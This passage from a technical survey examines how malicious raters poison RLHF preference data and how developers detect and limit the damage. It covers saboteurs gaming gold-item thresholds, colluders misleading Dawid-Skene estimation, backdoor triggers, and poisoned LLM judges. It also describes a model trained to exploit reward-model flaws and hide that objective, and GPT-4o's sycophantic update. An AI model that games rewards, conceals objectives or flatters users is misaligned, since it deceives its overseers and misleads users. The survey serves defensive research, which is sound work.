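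*A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) reports tracking accuracy well without gold items, by comparing several people's labels. Jung and colleagues object that this work relied entirely on simulation and assumed that everyone's accuracy drifts in the same simple way, which their own records contradict. A rater who suddenly turns malicious fits that assumption even less well.

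### Attackers who build a reputation first

Researchers who study online marketplaces call delayed sabotage a camouflage attack. The attacker first gives honest ratings to gain a buyer's trust, then lies to promote a dishonest seller. Attackers can also alternate between good and bad behaviour so that their average never falls far. If old behaviour counts as much as recent behaviour, an attacker's best plan is to cooperate first and cheat later.

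Qiu, Squicciarini and colleagues designed a system for tracking paid online workers who may be strategic or malicious. It combines gold items with comparisons between workers and keeps updating its estimate of each worker's reliability.

After a rater turns malicious, how quickly their reputation falls matters more than whether it eventually does. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) simulated companies in a computer chip supply chain, some of which behaved well for 500,000 transactions and then turned malicious. After enough further transactions, their reputations fell to about the level of companies that had been malicious all along, so the paper concludes that turning late gives no long-term advantage. This does little to protect a rating project, because a rater who labels 100 comparisons a day would need almost 14 years to complete 500,000,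 and the labels they flip while their score is still falling may already have been used to train a model.

### Paying for honest work

A company can also try to make good work pay better than bad. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a company that pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the rater passes a test on gold items. In this model, the more accurate the test becomes, the closer a rater who wants to save effort can work to the pass mark without much risk of losing the bonus. The uncertainty about who passes therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items, much more slowly than if raters' effort were fixed. Going from 25 items to 100 reduces the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.4.

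A saboteur can use the slack in the same way. If the pass mark is 70% and the rater would honestly score 75%, they can flip almost one label in ten indefinitely without their expected score dropping below the mark.

Hata and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,134 workers, varying the accuracy required and whether workers could see how they were doing. Workers didn't adjust their quality to the threshold. Those above it carried on as usual, and many of those below it left. This is evidence against the theory's assumption that raters save effort where they can, at least for simple image tasks in 2016, but a saboteur has much more reason to look for the threshold.

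Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and about a hundred gold items, with clear answers and the same format as ordinary work. They choose the pairs on which a reward model is most certain. In their test with 90 online raters, mistakes on these items were a better sign of poor work elsewhere than mistakes on questions that openly told raters which answer to select. Raters can still learn to recognise gold items of any kind, so detection can take longer than calculated above.

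Liu, Wang and colleagues compared a pass-or-fail bonus with pay that rises steadily with the rater's score, measuring how far each fell short of an ideal arrangement in which the company could see quality directly. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n with steadily rising pay, and more slowly with a bonus. Steadily rising pay also has no pass mark to aim for, so each extra flip on a checked item lowers the rater's pay.

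Chatbots make it harder to pay raters for effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers workers who have an AI assistant. If the assistant is nearly always right, a worker who accepts all its suggestions scores almost as well as one who checks them, so the cost of motivating people through accuracy-based pay grows without limit as the assistant improves. The paper proposes basing pay on a small number of planted tasks that the assistant gets wrong, so that only people who check its suggestions do well. This would discourage people from copying a chatbot but not from sabotaging the work.

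Other schemes deal with people who misreport their preferences to gain influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) treats rating as a game played over many rounds and aims to give truthful workers more influence or pay in the long run than those who misreport. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes strategyproof RLHF, a 2025 method with a trade-off between removing the incentive to lie and the quality of the trained model. It also covers older schemes for cases where nobody knows the right answer, which pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's.

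Most of these models assume that the rater wants money or influence and dislikes effort. A rater who cares more about doing damage than about the bonus can accept lower pay, and one who plans to leave soon has little to lose by cheating under a scheme that rewards honesty over many rounds. Pay tied to checks could even create saboteurs, because an honest rater who loses a bonus over a few close comparisons has a reason to resent the company.

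## Working out whom to trust when ratings overlap

The simplest way to combine several people's labels for the same comparison is to take the majority. Suppose 5% of a project's raters flip every label, the others are always right, and managers send each comparison to three people at random. A wrong label wins only if at least two of the three are hostile, which happens in about 0.7% of comparisons, compared with 5% when only one person rates each. Majority voting also works against someone planting a backdoor, because the other two raters will probably ignore the odd trigger word in the prompt and choose the safe answer.

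Overlapping ratings protect less against sabotage when honest raters are closely split between two answers. If 60% of honest raters prefer answer A, a majority of three honest raters will pick A 65% of the time. If a saboteur who always votes for B replaces one of them, A wins only 36% of the time, because both remaining honest raters have to choose it.

Majority voting fails when hostile raters coordinate and outnumber the honest ones on an item, which they can do even as a minority of the workforce. If raters choose their own tasks, two friends could take the same comparisons and outvote the third rater every time. Random assignment makes this unlikely on a large project, but not on a specialist subject where few raters are qualified. If only five lawyers can rate contract law, two who collude will both be on 30% of randomly chosen panels of three.

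### Estimating each rater's accuracy

A majority vote gives every rater the same weight, even one who has been in the minority a hundred times in a row. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) proposed a method that estimates how often each rater is wrong without knowing the true answers. Dawid and Skene developed it for patient records, and researchers now often use it to combine labels from online workers.

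If managers knew the right labels, they could easily measure each rater's accuracy, and if they knew each rater's accuracy, they could make a good estimate of the right labels. They know neither, so the method alternates between the two:

1. Guess the right label for each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each rater gave each label to each kind of item. This is the rater's error pattern.
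3. Work out again how likely each label is to be right, this time weighting each rater's vote by their error pattern.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities in place of the first guesses, until the numbers settle.

An error pattern can be lopsided. A rater might recognise nearly all safe messages but only half of the unsafe ones, for instance. For comparisons shown in random order, a single number is usually enough: the share a of the rater's labels that are right. The weight of that rater's vote is then

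```
weight = log( a / (1 - a) )
```

A rater who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39, and one who guesses has a weight of zero. A rater who is right 20% of the time has a weight of -1.39, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

Suppose three people label a large number of comparisons. Two are honest, and each is right 80% of the time. The third judges just as well but flips every label, so their labels are right 20% of the time. The majority is right in 70% of comparisons, which is worse than one honest rater alone. The table shows what happens when the method starts from those majority votes.

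| Pass | Estimated accuracy of each honest rater | Estimated accuracy of the flipper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 48% |
| 2 | 82% | 32% |
| 3 | 81% | 26% |
| 4 | 81% | 23% |
| Eventually | 80% | 20% |

The flipper's estimated accuracy starts at 48%, close to chance, because the two honest raters disagree on about a third of the comparisons, and the flipper's vote then decides the majority. An estimate below 50% gives the flipper a slightly negative weight, so on the next pass those comparisons go against the flipper's vote. This lowers the flipper's estimated accuracy, which makes the weight more negative, and the process repeats. The final labels are right 90% of the time, the same as if the third rater had been honest.

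Developers could also use these estimates on comparisons that only one person labelled. If 10% of a rater's comparisons were also labelled by other people, and those show that the rater flips labels, developers could discard or reverse the rater's labels on the other 90%.

### How a saboteur can mislead the method

The raters' labels in this example could equally well mean that every label the method settled on is wrong, that the two "honest" raters are right 20% of the time, and that the "flipper" is right 80% of the time. The method avoided this conclusion only because it started from a majority vote and most of the raters were honest. With two flippers and one honest rater, it would settle on the wrong labels and estimate that the flippers are right 80% of the time.

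Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, note that each pass improves the fit, but that the method can still settle on other wrong solutions, depending on where it starts. They get a better starting point by dividing the raters into three groups and studying how the groups' average labels vary together. They prove that from there the method is nearly as accurate as any method could be. There is no limit on how bad an individual rater can be, but within each group the right label has to be more common, on average, than any wrong one.

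The basic method also assumes that a rater makes mistakes at the same rate on every item with the same true label. A saboteur who targets one subject breaks this assumption. A rater who is normally right 75% of the time but flips every label on a subject that makes up 1% of their work is still right 74.5% of the time overall. Their vote has a weight of 1.07, compared with 1.10 for an honest rater with 75% accuracy, even on the subject they are sabotaging. Managers could estimate accuracy separately for each subject, but only if enough labels overlap within each one.

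Raters who coordinate can do even more damage, because the Dawid-Skene method assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Suppose five people label every comparison. Three are honest and right 75% of the time, while the other two have agreed to always pick the longer answer, which is the better one half the time. A majority vote gets 70% of the labels right. Dawid-Skene gets only 50%, because it rates the two colluders as always right and the three honest raters as guessing. The colluders agree on every item, and if they were working independently, the best explanation would be that they both know the right answers. Two raters who paste every task into the same chatbot could get inflated scores in the same way, without planning to.

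*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) finds that majority voting is robust to incorrect model assumptions, while the Dawid-Skene method is sensitive to them.

### When half the users are trolls

Most comparisons have only one label, so there may be no second rater to check the first against. Ju and colleagues tested methods that use a classifier in place of the second rater. Their benchmark, SafetyMix, has about 200 messages, each marked safe or unsafe by a simulated user. Each user supplies about ten. Half the users are always right and the other half are trolls.

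To clean the data, the researchers split it into three parts, trained a classifier on two and compared its predictions with the users' labels on the third. They repeated this until each part had been checked. They could then delete every label that differed from the prediction, delete everything from users whose labels differed too often, or do both. They trained a new classifier on what was left and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. The table gives its error rate, with safe and unsafe messages counting equally.

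| What the trolls do | No filtering | Suspect labels removed | Suspect users removed | Both | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls present | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Flip 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Flip 80% of labels, on hard messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Label 80% at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
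| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Submit only hard unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

When half the users flip 80% of their labels, 40% of all labels are wrong, which is close to the point where training stops working. Judging users and labels together removed most of the damage but also deleted a lot of good data. It deleted 83% of the troll examples, but these made up only 54% of all the examples it deleted.

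In the last row, the trolls submit unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, such as insults without swear words, and mark them all as safe. No method that Ju and colleagues tried improved on ordinary training here, and most did worse. They suspect this was partly because the classifier's training data lacked correctly labelled messages of this kind, so nothing contradicted the trolls' labels. A rater who sabotages a subject that nobody else rates would have the same advantage.

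These tests concern safety labels on single messages. Ju and colleagues didn't train a reward model on comparisons or use reinforcement learning to train a chatbot. A company with paid raters is also unlikely to face a workforce that is half hostile, and it would have thousands of labels by which to judge each rater instead of ten.

A developer could adapt the idea by training a reward model on everyone else's comparisons and counting how often it disagrees with each rater. If it matches 73% of honest raters' labels, as Rando and Tramèr's did, it would match about 64% of the labels from a rater who flips 20% of them. Telling the two kinds of rater apart would take about 215 labels, at the error rates used earlier for gold items. Because the reward model can check every label, the malicious rater would have flipped only about 43 by then, compared with 700 when gold items make up 5% of the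 work. Detection would take longer in practice, because honest raters who get harder comparisons or have unusual tastes would also disagree with the reward model more often.

### Decoding consistent trolls

Deleting a troll's labels wastes information if the troll is consistent. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, borrowed latent class analysis from essay marking, where several graders mark the same essay and some are stricter than others. The method, which works much like Dawid-Skene, sorts messages into two clusters according to who gave them which label, and estimates how each user tends to label the messages in each cluster.

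Ilagan simulated 50 users and 200 messages, with five users labelling each message, so each user labelled about 20. Either 50% or 90% of the users were trolls, who corrupted 80% or 95% of their labels. "Diligent" trolls flipped those labels, while "lazy" ones chose them at random. Honest users made mistakes 5% of the time.

When 90% of users were diligent trolls who flipped 95% of their labels, the method recovered the right labels with high accuracy and always beat majority voting. Someone who is nearly always wrong gives as much information as someone who is nearly always right. When the same share of users were lazy trolls, whose random labels contain no information, the method did badly and was sometimes worse than majority voting.

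Developers can't tell from the labels alone which cluster is safe, because of the mirror image problem. Ilagan assumed that the larger cluster was safe, which is reasonable for the messages of a decent chatbot. That assumption doesn't work for comparisons if the two answers appear in random order, because the first answer is then better about half the time and the clusters are about the same size. Developers would need some other clue, such as knowing that one answer came from a much stronger model.

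Ilagan's method needs at least twice as many messages as users, and it can't use labels from anyone who labels every message the same way. Ilagan lacked the computing power to compare it directly with the methods of Ju and colleagues. A saboteur who knew about the method could flip only some labels, which would make the saboteur's labels harder to decode but would also do less damage.

### What a few trusted labels buy

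Developers can choose between the two mirror-image readings of the data by labelling a few items themselves. If the labels recovered under one reading are 90% accurate and those under the other are 10% accurate, checking five items and choosing the reading that matches most of them picks the right one 99% of the time.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, studied a harder case, where most raters may be hostile, collude and know exactly how the honest ones behave. The aim is to pick out the best items, such as the top half. The honest raters must roughly agree with the manager about which items are better, and their errors must be independent.

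Trusted labels are essential once honest raters are in the minority. Hostile raters could form a group that behaves exactly like the honest one, except that they have shuffled which items they call good. The two groups would be equally consistent, so only the manager's own ratings could show which one to believe.

If 20% of raters are honest, they form one group with similar opinions, and at most five separate groups of that size can exist. The manager can compare each group's opinions with a few trusted ratings and keep the group that matches best. Finding the groups is harder, because two raters will seldom have rated the same item. Steinhardt and colleagues fill in the missing ratings by looking for a simple pattern across the whole table of raters and items, which works because honest raters' rows should be nearly the same.

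They prove that the work needed doesn't grow with the number of raters. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

```
ratings by the manager  ≈ 1 / (β · ε²)
ratings by each rater   ≈ 1 / (β · α³ · ε⁴)
```

where α is the share of honest raters, β is the share of items to select, and ε is how far the average quality of the selection may fall short of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. If α is 20%, β is 50% and ε is 0.2, the manager rates about 50 items. Each rater, however, rates about 156,000. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the number for raters could probably be lower, while the manager's is close to the minimum. The result therefore shows that a little trusted work can go a long way in principle, but it isn't a practical recipe when honest raters are scarce.

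It also limits only the average damage. A saboteur who corrupts 0.5% of the selection can easily stay within a tolerance of 0.2. Reducing ε to 0.005 would raise the manager's share to about 80,000 ratings. A few trusted labels are much more useful against a large group of bad raters than against one careful saboteur.

### Raters who exaggerate

Some raters do not want to damage the model but want it to suit their own tastes, and they may get more of what they want by exaggerating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters and two possible styles of answer. With labels added here for illustration, one rater cares only about clarity and the other only about humour.

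| Style | Clarity | Humour | Total value to both raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, training picks style A. But if the first rater labels comparisons as if they disliked humour as much as they like clarity, style A seems to be worth nothing to them. Its apparent total drops to 0.5, and training picks style B. The value to the first rater rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the value to the second falls from 0.5 to zero.

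One strategic rater can do much more harm in the worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct an example for a method that adds up everyone's estimated preferences, in which one rater pretends to care intensely about a feature that nobody values. The other raters each have weak preferences, so the false preference outweighs all of theirs and the trained model is almost worthless to the group.

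A training method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by labelling dishonestly. The researchers prove that with k raters, any such method in some cases achieves at most 1/k of the benefit that the best model would give the group, or 1% with 100 raters, however much data it has. To prove this, they treat raters as voters and use a classic theorem about elections. It shows that when there are three or more possible winners, the only fixed voting rule that nobody can manipulate is to let one voter decide everything, and that voter's favourite may be useless to everyone else.

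They get around this by accepting a small incentive to lie and making extra assumptions. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, then takes the median across raters. Suppose five raters value detail at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the last rater pretends to value it at 10, the average jumps from 0.4 to 2.28, but the median stays at 0.4. For the same reason, using the median limits how much a hostile minority can change the result.

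Taking the median discards information about how strongly people feel. If three raters mildly like long answers (0.1 each) and two strongly dislike them (-1 each), the average favours short answers and the median favours long ones. The method also needs enough varied labels from every rater to estimate each person's preferences separately. Its guarantees assume that rewards are a weighted sum of known features and that training can adjust each feature without affecting the others, which is unlikely to hold exactly for a language model. If honest raters are almost evenly split, a few hostile raters can still decide which side the median favours.

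### When dissent looks like trolling

Filters that rely on agreement can't distinguish malicious raters from those who sincerely disagree. Suppose 80% of raters always prefer blunt medical answers and 20% always prefer gentle ones. The Dawid-Skene method would estimate that the minority is nearly always wrong on these comparisons, and would count their votes for gentle answers as votes for blunt ones. The data would then seem to show complete agreement.

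When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters, 18.6% of harm verdicts flipped. A hundred people had scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The researchers grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied within random sets of that person's scores. They then repeatedly drew five people from the whole group and five from its more consistent half, and took a majority vote within each five on whether each request scored above 50.

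One reading is that the filter improved the data by removing answers that didn't reflect a settled view. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so unfiltered votes might make a chatbot too permissive. Some of the inconsistency is also hard to defend. One rater scored a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls 100, and a reworded request for much the same thing 0.

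The filter may instead have replaced one set of values with another. Raters count as "inconsistent" when their scores vary within a theme, but a theme can contain both mild and serious requests. Someone who gives 20 to one question about weapons and 100 to another may be drawing a sensible distinction, but can look less consistent than someone who gives both 100. If so, the filter removed people with more permissive or more finely graded views and left a stricter group to decide.

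The 18.6% figure doesn't show which reading is right, because it measures only how many verdicts changed, not which verdicts were correct. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model. They found no separate group of bad raters. Inconsistency varied gradually from person to person, and age, politics and other traits barely predicted it. In a second dataset, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which would look like trolling to anyone who saw only the scores.

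Managers can learn more from what a rater disagrees about than from how often the rater disagrees. A rater who disagrees with colleagues about blunt medical answers but agrees that a chatbot shouldn't help steal a car is probably sincere, while one who also disagrees about helping steal the car needs a closer look. But a saboteur who flips labels only on contested subjects will look just like a sincere dissenter, so a manager who keeps the dissenter's labels will have to keep the saboteur's too.

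## Safeguards in training and tests of the finished model

Some bad labels will get past every check on raters. Developers can still limit the damage during training, or notice it in the finished model before they release it.

### Separating prompts from ratings

A rater who plants a backdoor has to put the trigger in a prompt and flip the label on the same comparison. Rando and Tramèr suggest giving these two jobs to different people, which makes the attack much harder. Suppose 5% of prompt writers and 5% of raters belong to one hostile group, and managers assign prompts to raters at random. The group can add its trigger to 5% of prompts, but honest raters will judge 95% of those. Their labels train the reward model to prefer refusals even when the trigger is present, so the backdoor should fail unless the group also controls which raters get which prompts.

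Taking the PPO prompts from a separate source also helps, because the language model is then never trained on prompts containing the trigger. Neither measure stops a rater who flips labels on ordinary prompts.

Separating prompt writing from rating is harder on a public chatbot, where the same user writes the prompt and votes on the answer. A developer could have paid raters judge those conversations instead of training on the users' votes, much as OpenAI has contractors rate real conversations on Project Lily.

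### Capping each rater's share

A cap on each rater's share of the labels limits the damage one person can do, even if nobody catches them. To keep every rater below 0.5% of the labels, a project needs more than 200 people, and to keep them below 0.1% it needs more than 1,000. In a dataset of 42,500 comparisons, a 0.1% cap allows each person 42 labels. Under that cap, about five hostile raters could flip 212 labels, and about fifty could flip 5% of the dataset.

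But managers learn very little about someone who supplies only 42 labels. If they check 5% of the work, they see two labels from each rater, but in the earlier example it took about 175 checks to tell an honest rater from one who flips a fifth of their labels. Caps also don't work if one person can open several accounts, and they do little for specialist subjects. If five lawyers rate contract law, at least one must supply 20% or more of the labels.

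A developer who can't recruit more people can give a busy rater's labels less weight in the loss. If one rater supplied 4% of the labels and each of those labels gets a quarter of the normal weight, that rater's influence falls to about 1%. This also discards most of the information in an honest rater's labels.

### Searching for harmful comparisons

An influence function estimates what a single comparison did to a reward model, without the expense of retraining. It needs a small trusted set of comparisons, and estimates how the model's loss on that set would change if one training comparison counted slightly more:

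```
influence of comparison i = - (slopes of trusted loss) · H⁻¹ · (slopes of loss on i)
```

The slopes are the rates at which each loss changes with each model parameter, and H is the curvature of the training loss around the trained model. If the two sets of slopes point in opposite directions, learning from comparison i makes the trusted labels harder to predict, so the influence is positive and the comparison is suspect.

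Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested this on an eight-billion-parameter reward model and 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. In one test they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another 4.17% to favour flattering ones. When a flipped comparison was paired at random with an unflipped one, the flipped one had the higher influence about 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Guessing would give 50%, and the other scoring methods they tried gave about 60%.

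The method also found mistakes that nobody had planted. In the original data, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious comparisons to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. Computing time isn't a serious obstacle, since processing 100,000 comparisons took about 11 hours.

Rare flips are still hard to find this way. Suppose 212 of 42,500 labels are flipped and a developer reviews the 10% of comparisons with the highest influence scores. If the scores of flipped and unflipped comparisons follow bell curves of equal width, a ranking that places a flipped comparison above an unflipped one 80% of the time would put about 97 of the flips among the 4,250 reviewed. The developer would read more than 40 unflipped comparisons for every flip found, and over half the flips would stay in the data.

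A secret trigger is a worse problem, because the trusted set must cover the behaviour the developer is worried about. Min and colleagues used concise answers to find a bias towards length, and as few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough. But when the set came from a different dataset, the ranking was right only 62% of the time. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't include it in the trusted set, so flips that matter only when the trigger is present may look harmless.

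Results from other kinds of training data are more encouraging. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a study of summarisation models, the most influential fifth of the training examples contained 87% to 89% of the poisoned ones. In *f-INE* (2025), the most influential fifth contained more than 60% of the instructions that researchers had poisoned to make a model negative about Joe Biden. Both attacks gave the model text to imitate, which may leave a clearer trace than a flipped label.

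Simpler searches also have limits. Developers can't delete all harmful prompts, because safety training needs them. Methods that look for statistical outliers missed the poisoned comparisons that Pathmanathan and colleagues created.

Preference data can teach a model a bad behavior even when no individual comparison is bad. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model. During direct preference optimization (DPO), the rate at which it abandoned a correct answer when a user objected rose from 12% to 32%. In about half of the 260,000 comparisons, a large model had written the chosen answer and a small one the rejected answer. The large model's answers were usually better, but it also gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on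 this half alone produced a rate of 35%, while training on it with all the labels reversed produced a rate of 0.6%.

None of the comparisons showed a model giving in. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the most suspicious comparisons without reducing the behaviour, although the same search method had earlier reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63% with only 30,000 deletions. The skew was spread thinly across the dataset.

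A lone saboteur would have difficulty using this, because the full effect took at least 75,000 comparisons, or 750 days' work at 100 a day. A data company that chose which models wrote the answers could produce the same effect without falsifying any labels.

### Losses that tolerate flips

If flips are random and the developer knows their rate e, a small change to the loss can cancel them on average. Sayak Ray Chowdhury and colleagues published a version for DPO in 2024:

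```
corrected loss = [ (1 - e) · loss(given label) - e · loss(opposite label) ] / (1 - 2e)
```

Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the correct labels. But if the flips all fall on one subject, the correction increases the damage. Suppose 5% of all labels are flipped, including every label on a subject where 90% of honest raters prefer the safe answer. On that subject, ordinary training scores the safe answer 2.20 below the unsafe one. The corrected loss treats some of the remaining votes for the safe answer as errors, so the gap widens to 2.83.

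In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed a version of DPO for flips that an attacker has chosen. It builds on the fixed shift that a flipped label causes in the gradient of log-linear DPO. The size of that shift is the same whichever label is correct, so a developer can calculate how much damage each comparison could do without knowing which ones are flipped:

```
score_i = β · || features of one answer - features of the other ||
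```

The method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons with the highest scores and averages the ordinary DPO loss over the rest:

```
Trim-K loss = 1/(N - K) · sum over kept comparisons of
              -log sigmoid( β · log(π(chosen)/π_start(chosen))
                          - β · log(π(rejected)/π_start(rejected)) )
```

N is the number of comparisons. A gentler version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps every comparison but reduces the weight of the top K. It multiplies the loss on the comparison ranked j by e^(-(K+1-j)/τ), where τ controls how gradually the weight changes with rank. With the settings in the main experiment, the top-ranked comparison kept about 9% of its normal weight, and the one ranked K kept almost all of it.

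If δ is the highest score left after trimming, the surviving flips can shift the gradient by at most K·δ/(N-K). Removing good data adds a separate error, which the paper also bounds. These guarantees assume log-linear DPO and training that stays within a limited distance of the starting model. They also require K to be at least the true number of flips. If K is larger than that, the developer throws away more good data than necessary. The method doesn't need trusted labels.

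Yang and colleagues tested trimming on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far each model's answer probabilities were from those of a model trained on the correct labels. When the flips fell on the highest-scoring comparisons, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This test favours trimming because it removes exactly the comparisons this attacker targets.

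Trim-K helped much less against an attacker who chose flips to steer the model towards a particular target. In this test, the researchers added a penalty to DPO for moving away from the starting parameters. Adding Trim-K as well lowered the distance from 0.1296 to 0.1176, a reduction of 9%.

The researchers call the 30% flip rate a severe stress test. In further experiments, the penalised versions beat ordinary DPO when the attacker could flip 20% to 30% of labels, but at lower rates trimming and the penalty could do more harm than the attack. One hostile rater on a large project could flip well under 20% of the labels. The main experiments also trained weights on 384 fixed features rather than training a chatbot, so it is too early to recommend the method for protecting chatbots.

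An easier precaution is to keep the model closer to its starting point during training. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that DPO models were harder to poison with a higher β, the setting that controls how strongly the model is held to that starting point. A higher β also limits what the model learns from honest raters.

### What ordinary tests catch

Safety tests are good at finding general damage. A developer can give the new model a thousand harmful requests and compare its refusals with the previous version's. If many flipped labels raised the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 5%, the developer would see about 50 harmful answers instead of 10.

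Smaller changes are easy to miss. The attack that Wang and colleagues used to lengthen a model's answers raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 9.9%. A test of a thousand prompts would be barely large enough to distinguish those rates. If a rater sabotages a subject that makes up 1% of the test, only ten of the thousand prompts can reveal the sabotage.

A backdoor can leave the results of an ordinary test unchanged, as it did with Rando and Tramèr's reward models. Scores may even improve after poisoning. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the poisoned comparisons favoured answers with a negative attitude to AI, but the trained models still did better on the ordinary benchmark because the other 90% of the data was not poisoned.

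Testers could try to guess a trigger. Testing each word in a vocabulary of 100,000 on ten harmful requests would take a million answers, which is feasible for a large company. Testing every two-word phrase would take 100 billion answers. If testers had access to the training prompts, they could start with the far shorter list of unusual phrases that recur in them.

The timing of tests also matters. Sanderson and colleagues found that combined attacks succeeded where single ones failed, and they warn of a "single-attacker illusion". A developer who simulates attacks only on the reward model, with clean data everywhere else, could wrongly conclude that 5% poisoning is safe.

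### What access to the training data added

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether auditors could find a problem that a model had been trained to hide. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes how one group trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models. According to one document, reward models give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. The group then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the flaws, and it began to exploit the other five as well. It had learned to do whatever it had read would earn high scores from reward models. The group also trained it not to admit this.

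Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model.

| Team | Access | Result | Total working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | Found the objective | 1.5 hours |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | Found the objective | 31 hours |
| 3 | Model's internals and training data, but without one of the main tools for studying internals | Found the objective | 10 hours |
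| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 hours |

The comparison between teams 3 and 4 is the most informative, because team 3 did not use the model's internals. It started the model's replies with words suggesting a private plan, noticed that the continuations mentioned reward models, and planned to search the training data for that phrase. By then it had just found the invented documents through a fictional name that recurred in the data. Team 4 could question the model in the same way but had no data to search, and it identified fewer than 15% of the unwanted behaviours.

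The four teams differed in size and background, so their results can't show precisely how much data access helped. Their search was also easier than a search for flipped labels would be, because the invented documents described the flaws in plain English, though they made up only 0.01% of the pretraining text the teams received. A flipped comparison contains no such explanation, and Marks and colleagues expect some of their techniques to work less well when a behaviour comes from many weak influences, as it did in OLMo 3.

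Still, an outside tester without access to the comparisons is in much the same position as team 4. The most useful records for investigating a suspected rater problem are the comparisons and who labelled each one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update shows how a skewed training signal can get through a large company's tests, although no one is known to have acted maliciously. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' ratings, and that each had looked beneficial on its own.

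Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated evaluations, which generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with reactions to the existing model. The users appeared to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none specifically reported flattery, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for it. The company relied on the evaluations and the user trial, and released the update.

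The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The model had flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

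The user trial measured, among other things, thumbs up and thumbs down, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had added to the training. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the trial too. This weakness also matters for malicious ratings, because a developer who tests a reward model on labels from the raters who trained it will tend to miss any mistakes those raters share. The test labels need to come from other people.

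OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for flattery and treat problems with a model's general behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is only testers' impressions.

### Replacing the raters

Automatically checked rewards leave raters no labels to flip, but they don't work for judging tone or whether a refusal was reasonable. Developers can use a language model to judge those things, but a malicious rater could corrupt the judge's training data. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to score answers from 1 to 5, and planted a backdoor that made it give high scores to any answer containing a trigger. One of the attackers they consider is a malicious rater who can write text and choose its label. With a single rare word in 1% of the judge's training data, the attacker's model received three times the score it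 deserved.

In these experiments, the attacker also controlled the model being judged and trained it to write the trigger every time. A chatbot in ordinary training would have to produce the trigger by chance before the judge could reward it, which is unlikely for a rare word but quite possible for a common phrase. Training would then push the chatbot to use the trigger more often. One corrupted judge could also affect every model that developers train with it.

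Safety classifiers have the same weakness. Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of a classifier's training data and got it to pass more than 80% of toxic prompts as safe. A developer who uses such a classifier to look for hostile raters therefore needs to know who labelled its training data.

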